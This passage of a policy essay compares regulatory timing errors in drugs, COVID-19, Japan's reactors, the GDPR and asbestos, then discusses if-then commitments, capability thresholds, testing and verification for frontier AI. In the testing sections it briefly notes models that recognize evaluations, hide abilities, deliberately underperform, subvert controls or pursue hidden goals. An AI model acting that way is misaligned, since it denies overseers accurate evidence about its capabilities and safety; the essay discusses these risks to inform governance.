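The main weakness is that the results depend heavily on assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of the drugs tested work. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. At a threshold above 50%, the FDA would approve a drug even if the patients who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo. If only 40% worked, the same equations give a threshold of about 17%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every drug has average side effects. If a drug for pancreatic cancer had side effects twice as bad as the average, the best threshold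 would be about 13%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo use the 60% example to argue that the FDA should consider what it already knows about a drug. That is sensible, but it would also give an optimistic official a respectable reason to approve a drug on very little evidence. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. A comment on the draft, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes with some disappointment that the draft's first proposed approach is to calibrate trials to the rate at which useless drugs pass.

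### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA also has deadlines for reviewing drugs, which Congress and the drug industry wanted because reviews took so long. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, or if it left the market.

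The FDA found mistakes in the data from Carpenter's original study, and Carpenter corrected them and added more recent cases. According to FiercePharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the revision reduced the ratio but didn't change the basic finding. Carpenter said the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News.

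These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the ratio noticeably. Drugs were also not randomly assigned to the deadline. Reviewers may decide easy cases early and leave doubtful ones until last, in which case some of the extra problems would have occurred without a deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli make a similar criticism of a 2012 follow-up study, saying it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors.

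The deadlines may have been worthwhile even if they caused the safety problems. About nine more of the 88 drugs had problems than the 5% rate would predict, but the deadlines also brought effective drugs to patients sooner, and the comparison of safety problems doesn't measure that benefit.

### Why a week mattered in March 2020

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) used reported infections, reported deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how fast COVID-19 was spreading in each American county. They then simulated the same spring with the same controls starting earlier. In the preprint, starting one week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections (95% interval 55% to 68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46% to 62%). The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) includes these figures in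 its summary.

The effect is so large because each infection causes more infections. If the number of infected people doubles every $d$ days until controls begin, then starting controls a week earlier means starting with $2^{-7/d}$ times as many infected people. Later infections and their consequences shrink in roughly the same proportion. A reduction of 62% matches a doubling time of about five days.

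| Doubling time | Prevented by starting one week earlier | Prevented by starting two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 80% | 96% |
| 5 days | 62% | 86% |
| 10 days | 38% | 62% |
| 4 months | 4% | 8% |

Controls that start earlier need not last longer, since there are fewer infections to bring down. Pei and colleagues also found that waiting longer to bring back controls after relaxing them leads to a stronger rebound in infections.

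All of this comes from simulations, which assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer Americans had died and many still thought the virus was a distant problem. Suppose the earlier controls had only halved the growth rate during the extra week, and the full effect had come on the actual date. With a five-day doubling time, they would have prevented 38% of infections instead of 62%.

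A Johns Hopkins review of the preprint points out that Pei and colleagues treated all the controls as one package, so the results can't show whether closing schools or ordering people to stay at home mattered more. The reviewers also think the results apply mainly to densely populated areas. Because the simulations leave out what the controls cost, they show how much difference a week made, but not how strict the controls should have been.

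### Japan's reactors

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations. Power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. It concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

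In a brief published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues count an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. Deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years, but only if the areas they studied are typical of the whole country. The abstract of their 2021 journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about prices and cold weather but drops the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

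That claim also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was justified, because closing reactors in 2011 could only prevent future accidents. If the shutdown caused about 340 deaths a year (1,362 divided by four), it would save lives overall only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima at least once every four years. Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years with one accident of that size. On these figures, a permanent shutdown would be justified only if the next accident were likely to be about 11 times as deadly, or if accidents had become much more likely than that record suggests.

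A single accident in 45 years is very little evidence about how often to expect one. Closing the reactors for inspection may have been reasonable when nobody knew whether the others had the same weaknesses, but the case against keeping them all closed for years is much stronger. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the shutdown look worse.

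Most of the accident's own toll came from the evacuation rather than radiation. Some evacuation was necessary, but moving frail hospital patients in a hurry was dangerous. Japan acted too late to prevent the accident, and its response over the next few weeks was probably too strict in some respects.

### Apps after the GDPR

The European Union passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. It required app developers to ask users before collecting data for targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and delete the data held about them.

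Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to make them, they estimate that the GDPR reduced both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

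According to a critique from the University of Oxford (2022), the estimate of how many apps disappeared because of the GDPR is probably too high. Janßen and colleagues compared the store before and after the law without a control group, so they couldn't tell how many apps would have disappeared during those months anyway. If that share were a fifth, for example, the law would account for 13 percentage points instead of 33. A good control group is hard to find because the GDPR applies to developers anywhere in the world who serve European users.

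The drop in new apps matters more to the long-run estimate. This loss is easy to overlook and hard to measure because users notice when an app they like disappears, but not when a developer decides not to make one. If the law caused only part of the drop, the estimated loss to consumers would be smaller.

The law also achieved some of its aims. NBER's research summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that European apps became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues don't estimate the value of that change, so their figures can't establish that the law was too strict. Judging by the timing of the exits, two years' notice didn't prevent a large disruption. Many developers may have decided that complying wasn't worth the trouble, in which case more notice wouldn't have helped.

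### How often are alarms false?

Each of these studies covers one case, but the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects dozens. In most of them, governments ignored warnings about a danger, such as asbestos, lead in petrol or overfishing. The damage was often enormous. For example, edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in asbestos.

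The agency looked for false alarms to include in the first volume but found none strong enough. For the second, as Irish Environment describes, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a risk that turned out to be minor or non-existent. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms. In one, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. The other three were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease.

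Two researchers accepted four of the 88 complaints on one list as false alarms, which is less than 5%. That share doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be needless, because the researchers put many of the other cases in categories such as "the jury is still out". Under this approach, a case doesn't count as a false alarm until there is good evidence that the risk was small. Such evidence can be almost impossible to get, particularly if the regulation ended the activity that would have produced it.

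The agency's collection of missed dangers has a similar problem, because it selects warnings that proved right. Suppose scientists raised 1,000 warnings and 50 were correct. A book about those 50 would not show that a government acting on every warning would have been wrong 950 times. Whether that would be a bad policy depends on how much harm each needless restriction did compared with an asbestos disaster. The collection gives a good idea of how bad missed dangers can be, but not of how many warnings deserve a strict response.

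The opposite mistake is also easy to make. edie mentions the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000, as a possible false alarm for a later volume. Very little went wrong that day, perhaps because the danger was exaggerated, or perhaps because programmers had spent years fixing the bug. If a slowdown prevented an AI catastrophe, critics could likewise call the warning a false alarm because nothing had gone wrong.

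### Which features carry over to AI?

| Case | Error | Measured cost | Closeness to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug standards | Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others | Best threshold about 24–28% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, against 2.5% | Low for catastrophes, higher for everyday harms |
| Drug deadlines | Possibly rushed | Serious problems in 15% of deadline approvals, against 5% of others | High for safety reviews |
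| COVID-19 | Too late | 55% of early deaths, from one week's delay | High for attacks that spread by themselves |
| Japan's reactors | Too strict after an accident | Perhaps more than 1,362 deaths in four years | Moderate for a long shutdown |
| GDPR | Possibly too strict | Up to a third of apps, and half of new ones | High for small developers, low for frontier companies |
| Asbestos | Too late | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Moderate for hidden harms |

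AI's clearest similarity with the epidemic is exponential growth, but the epidemic grew much faster. A week's delay in March 2020 allowed about 1.4 doublings. If AI time horizons double every four months, that much growth takes about five and a half months, so a week's delay in the epidemic compares better to a delay of a few months in AI policy.

Twice as many infections cause roughly twice as many deaths, but a model with twice the time horizon might do no extra damage or vastly more. The comparison with COVID-19 works better for the botnet that Amodei fears, because hijacked computers can be used to hijack others. Their number could double in hours or days, so a government might have less time than it had in the pandemic.

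**Irreversibility** makes the drug figures a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, Japan could restart its reactors, and a developer can put an app back in the store. Deaths are permanent in all these fields, but a single wrong decision rarely threatens a whole country. Montazerhodjat and Lo can also weigh average harms because the FDA judges many drugs and learns from the results. A government deciding about a model that might cause human extinction can't make the decision 100 times and adjust the standard afterward. Their method could still produce an answer, but it would depend almost entirely on somebody's estimate of the risk.

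Rivalry is mostly missing from these cases. A drug company that runs careful trials doesn't lose the American market to one that skips them, because the FDA requires trials from both. Japan gave no other country a reason to run reactors less safely when it closed its own. The effects measured in these cases therefore don't include losing the lead to China, which opponents of an American AI slowdown fear most, or any benefit a common rule would have in easing the race.

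The GDPR is the nearest parallel to an AI rule in one large market that also binds foreign companies. Its burden probably fell hardest on small developers, who had little revenue to pay for compliance. The frontier AI laws in California and New York apply only to a few very large companies, so they are unlikely to drive out a third of the developers. A law covering every use of AI could have an effect more like the GDPR's.

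**Speed of feedback** varies widely. Governments can tell from new COVID-19 infections within weeks whether controls are working, but safety problems with a drug can take years to appear, and mesothelioma usually develops decades after someone breathes in asbestos. Some AI problems surface quickly, and Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in within days. But a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing some other goal might give no sign of it until it has the chance to do serious damage. Asbestos is a more useful comparison than COVID-19 for that danger, but it killed gradually enough for doctors to count the victims and persuade governments to act, and an AI catastrophe might happen too quickly for that.

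The finding about drug deadlines may apply best to AI, because it concerns people reviewing evidence under pressure, whatever the technology. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. Trump's June order gave the US government up to 30 days with a new AI model, and Amodei's waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. If companies may go ahead once the deadline passes, reviewers who still have doubts must either object without proof or give in. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when the company released Astra.

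## How can rules make a mistake less costly?

Regulators in all of these fields sometimes acted at the wrong time or with the wrong strictness, and the people who write AI rules will too. Those people can limit the damage by making restrictions depend on future evidence, or by making the rules easy to correct.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a restriction to what a model can do, so nobody has to guess the date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example has four parts:

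1. The capability is giving advice so good that a malicious person with about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, has a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
2. The ideal test would be an experiment in which novices try to build the weapon with the model's help. Since that is far too dangerous, developers use harmless substitutes, or just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.
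3. The safeguards must prevent determined users from getting this advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights.
4. A developer without these safeguards has to halt. It may not release the model or even store it, and it would probably have to stop development once the capability was close.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to a rule that requires safeguards only once tests find a dangerous capability. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests.

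Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger needs a buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches $D$ hours, and horizons double every $d$ months. If the safeguards take $L$ months to build, the developer tests every $g$ months, and a test may understate the horizon by a factor of $m$, then work on the safeguards has to start when the measured horizon reaches

$$T = \frac{D}{m \cdot 2^{(L+g)/d}}$$

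The table uses a danger point of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and a doubling time of four months.

| Time to build safeguards | Time between tests | Test may understate the horizon by | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | None | Nothing | 40 hours |
| 8 months | 4 months | Nothing | 20 hours |
| 8 months | 4 months | A factor of 2 | 10 hours |
| 8 months | 4 months | A factor of 4 | 5 hours |
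| None (already built) | 4 months | A factor of 2 | 40 hours |

A model crosses the 10-hour trigger 16 months before the danger, so a developer with accurate tests would start building safeguards much earlier than necessary. If the safeguards already exist, the trigger can be four times as high, and the rule will burden fewer harmless models. A developer that is really willing to halt can also use a smaller buffer, because it can build the safeguards during the halt. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) applies the same idea to AI that does AI research, with two thresholds and a list of measures that developers should have ready before each.

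### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an if-then commitment covering three areas of capability, including hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence Astra might reach that level. Besides the August pauses, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

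The commitment evidently had some effect, since OpenAI took expensive precautions before it was sure they were necessary. But a clear threshold does little good if the developer can accept any safeguard it likes. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and released Astra although its testers couldn't judge whether the model was safe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned about this. It points out that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

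Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold. The company had good reason to revise its rules, because it had just learned a lot from the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company is most tempted to loosen a rule when it is about to stop a valuable model, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same year. One remedy would be to apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models whose training hasn't started. The company would then have to loosen its rules before knowing which model would benefit.

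Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. In 2024 he thought the practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years. California now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but it lets them choose their own triggers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, to meet the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that no law requires.

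### When a test can't settle the question

Most tests are easier than the dangerous task they stand in for. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't guide anyone through making a virus, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. These tests are therefore useful for showing that a model is far from the threshold, but they stop being useful for this once the best models pass them.

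METR's measurements have the same problem. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. A regulator with a trigger at 10 or 40 hours couldn't have told whether the model had crossed it. The longer tasks METR added in November should help until those become too short as well.

Tests are even less reliable if models recognize them, as Astra did about half the time. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or hide its abilities, and either would make it look safer than it is. Karnofsky recommends having skilled researchers try to elicit a model's best possible performance. That helps with a model that needs better instructions or tools, but may not be enough with one that deliberately underperforms.

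A rule can treat an inconclusive test result as if the model had crossed the threshold, which would give developers a reason to pay for better tests. However, Karnofsky thinks nobody will be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a rule that required certainty would restrict every model forever. The rule has to specify how much doubt is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a missed danger would do.

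Regulators could also use evidence from a company's ordinary work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to equipment instead of people, and how often AI models subvert the controls on them. A model could fail a test on purpose more easily than it could fake a change in how an entire company works. But outsiders would need the company's data. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available evidence on automated AI research as patchy and almost entirely voluntary.

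Developers may also ignore a trigger after a model has crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and the essay argues that companies should pause now. Its triggers were chosen with hindsight, and some of the behaviour did little harm, so a pause in response might have been a false alarm. Still, a company that dismisses a trigger after a model has crossed it should have to explain what it has learned since setting it.

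### Thresholds that somebody can revise

Limits on training compute are easier to check than limits on capability, but they become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs as an example. A few months after the bill was vetoed, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is still large.

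How to update a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Suppose, as in the overhang example, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a developer can match the capability of a model at the old threshold with a ninth of the compute, so if the rule is aimed at a fixed danger, the threshold should fall to a ninth of its old value. But the largest models will also be using 16 times as much compute, so a rule meant to cover only the frontier would need a threshold 16 times higher. An agency told only to keep the threshold "up to date" could justify moving it in either direction.

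Winter and Bullock want legislatures to let an agency define "frontier model", because the agency can change the definition without a new law. They accept that officials are less accountable than legislators, and would limit how much power the agency gets. They also warn that being able to change a number in the definition doesn't help if the rest is fixed. The EU's AI Act leaves it largely to a regulator to decide which models are the riskiest, but it regulates models instead of companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

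The evolving limits that Altman and Brockman proposed are also revisable thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), their proposal leaves the role of governments open. If the companies could raise the limits themselves, they would be tempted to do so, just as they are with their own frameworks.

### Expiry dates

A legislature can also give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless legislators renew it. This is a good idea for a law like the one in the earlier example, which guarded against a possible loss of 400. That law cost 5 in its first year and 45 afterwards, and a review at the end of the first year showed whether the danger was real.

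Whether a law expires or continues by default matters only when legislators are deadlocked, because otherwise they would act on the review and renew a good law or repeal a bad one. If deadlock is equally likely whatever the review finds, keeping the law costs 45 and prevents an average loss of $400p$, where $p$ is the probability that the danger is real. The law should expire by default only if $p$ is below about 11%. If the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 400, that threshold falls to 0.45%.

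Deadlock is common in the United States, where Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that Congress passed into law in 2023. A temporary power can outlast its original expiry date, and a useful protection can lapse. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it.

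### Reporting before restricting

Reporting duties do relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be small. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of writing the reports, though the companies already collected much of the information. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

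The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require something similar. According to IFP, developers would have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements would cover the months before release that many other rules miss.

IFP also wants companies to publish how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving, but it opposes making this compulsory. Voluntary publication would reduce the burden on companies, but it would weaken any trigger based on those figures, because a company near the threshold could stop publishing them. Confidential reports to the government would protect trade secrets and still let officials apply the trigger.

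### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. If one regulator's methods don't work, the failure affects only the companies that hired that regulator. The government can revoke the regulator's licence without passing a new law, and other regulators may already have better methods.

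The obvious danger of private regulation is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Winter and Bullock support a well-designed system of private regulation, but point out that it still needs a capable government office to license and supervise the regulators. The government would therefore still have to build expertise.

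Dean Ball's version is voluntary and protects companies that join from some lawsuits. This would attract members, but it could make a regulator's mistake more harmful. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, the company would also worry less about having to pay for the damage.

### Building the option to slow down

Reporting and licensing prepare a government to understand AI, but it would need other tools to slow AI down. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" and that no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they don't ask for a slowdown now. According to Fist and Khan, who work at IFP, the official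 OpenAI and Anthropic accounts both posted messages supporting it.

The letter doesn't specify the tools. IFP's proposals are more detailed, and many are ways to check what a data centre is doing without seeing the company's secrets. Inspectors could measure its power use to tell whether it is training models or serving customers, or rerun a small sample of its work to check the reported results. A trusted AI model could inspect confidential files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

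None of this technology is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without it, governments could check compliance only by crude methods such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that pacing could then become "a euphemism for pausing". Even people who dislike slowdowns have a good reason to want the tools built early, because a government that lacks them may impose much stricter limits in a crisis.

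| Proposal | What it would build | Cost if the danger is small |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | International tools for slowing frontier AI | No estimate |
| IFP | A larger federal AI testing centre, verification technology, guidelines for rapid progress, better defences against hacking and disease | At least $84 million a year for the centre, $80 million a year for detecting new diseases, perhaps tens of millions for a test cluster |
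| Winter and Bullock | Reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, expert staff, security standards | Mostly public money, plus some paperwork and lawsuits for companies |

If the test cluster costs $50 million, the IFP items in the table would cost about $870 million over five years. They would be worth that if they reduced the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.09 percentage points. The total leaves out some other items, such as a data centre built to be fully verifiable. But much of the money would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous, since better disease detection also helps against natural epidemics. Being useful in that case is one of IFP's five tests for a good early measure. The others are that the measure should target only activities that could cause serious, irreversible harm, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, not put careful companies or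 countries at a disadvantage, and not create an agency that someone is likely to misuse.

Winter and Bullock go further and would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". Spending that much money is easier to defend than spending that much political capital, which Leicht thinks campaigners used up on earlier bills. A legislator who fights hard for a testing budget may have less influence left when a binding limit becomes necessary.

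### Could the reserve powers do harm?

The risk of a needless slowdown may cost more than the budget. If having the tools ready adds a 1% chance that a government imposes a needless slowdown costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is more than the five-year cost above. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government given coercive powers will find reasons to use them, but they reply that most of their proposals don't add such powers. For example, an agency that tests models well has no more power to punish a company than one that tests them badly. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its political opponents. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers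 meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company over a contract negotiation.

That dispute also shows that a government can misuse powers that weren't designed for AI. Refusing to write an AI law therefore doesn't prevent abuse, and a narrow power with court review could be safer than an improvised order. This argument is weaker for verification technology. A system that can prove what every large data centre is doing would help enforce a treaty, but it could also help a government control who may use AI.

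Industry could capture the new institutions too. IFP would place government staff inside AI companies, let the testing centre contract directly with those companies, and have industry help lead verification. The government needs the companies' knowledge, but officials who depend on a company's cooperation, and may hope to work there later, could hesitate to report that it has crossed a threshold. Publishing the thresholds in advance and using more than one group of testers would make such pressure easier to notice.

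Critics on the other side think these designs put off the real decision. One objection in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* is that if-then commitments are a plan to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The essay's answer is a treaty that would give countries an interest in checking each other. That would help with rivalry, but it wouldn't make the test for the brink more accurate. The buffer addresses that problem if the developer sets it for the worst plausible measurement error rather than the average one.

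The criticism applies more strongly to plans without triggers. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, but don't define what evidence would make it clear. IFP wants the government to draft risk thresholds without committing to act on them. Keeping the decision open lets officials use what they learn, but companies and rival governments will press them to wait for a little more evidence each time. A possible compromise is an automatic but short response, such as a 60-day halt when a model crosses a threshold. A mistaken trigger would then cause a two-month delay. Officials would have to give public reasons for extending or ending the halt, which would make it harder for them to ignore a correct trigger.
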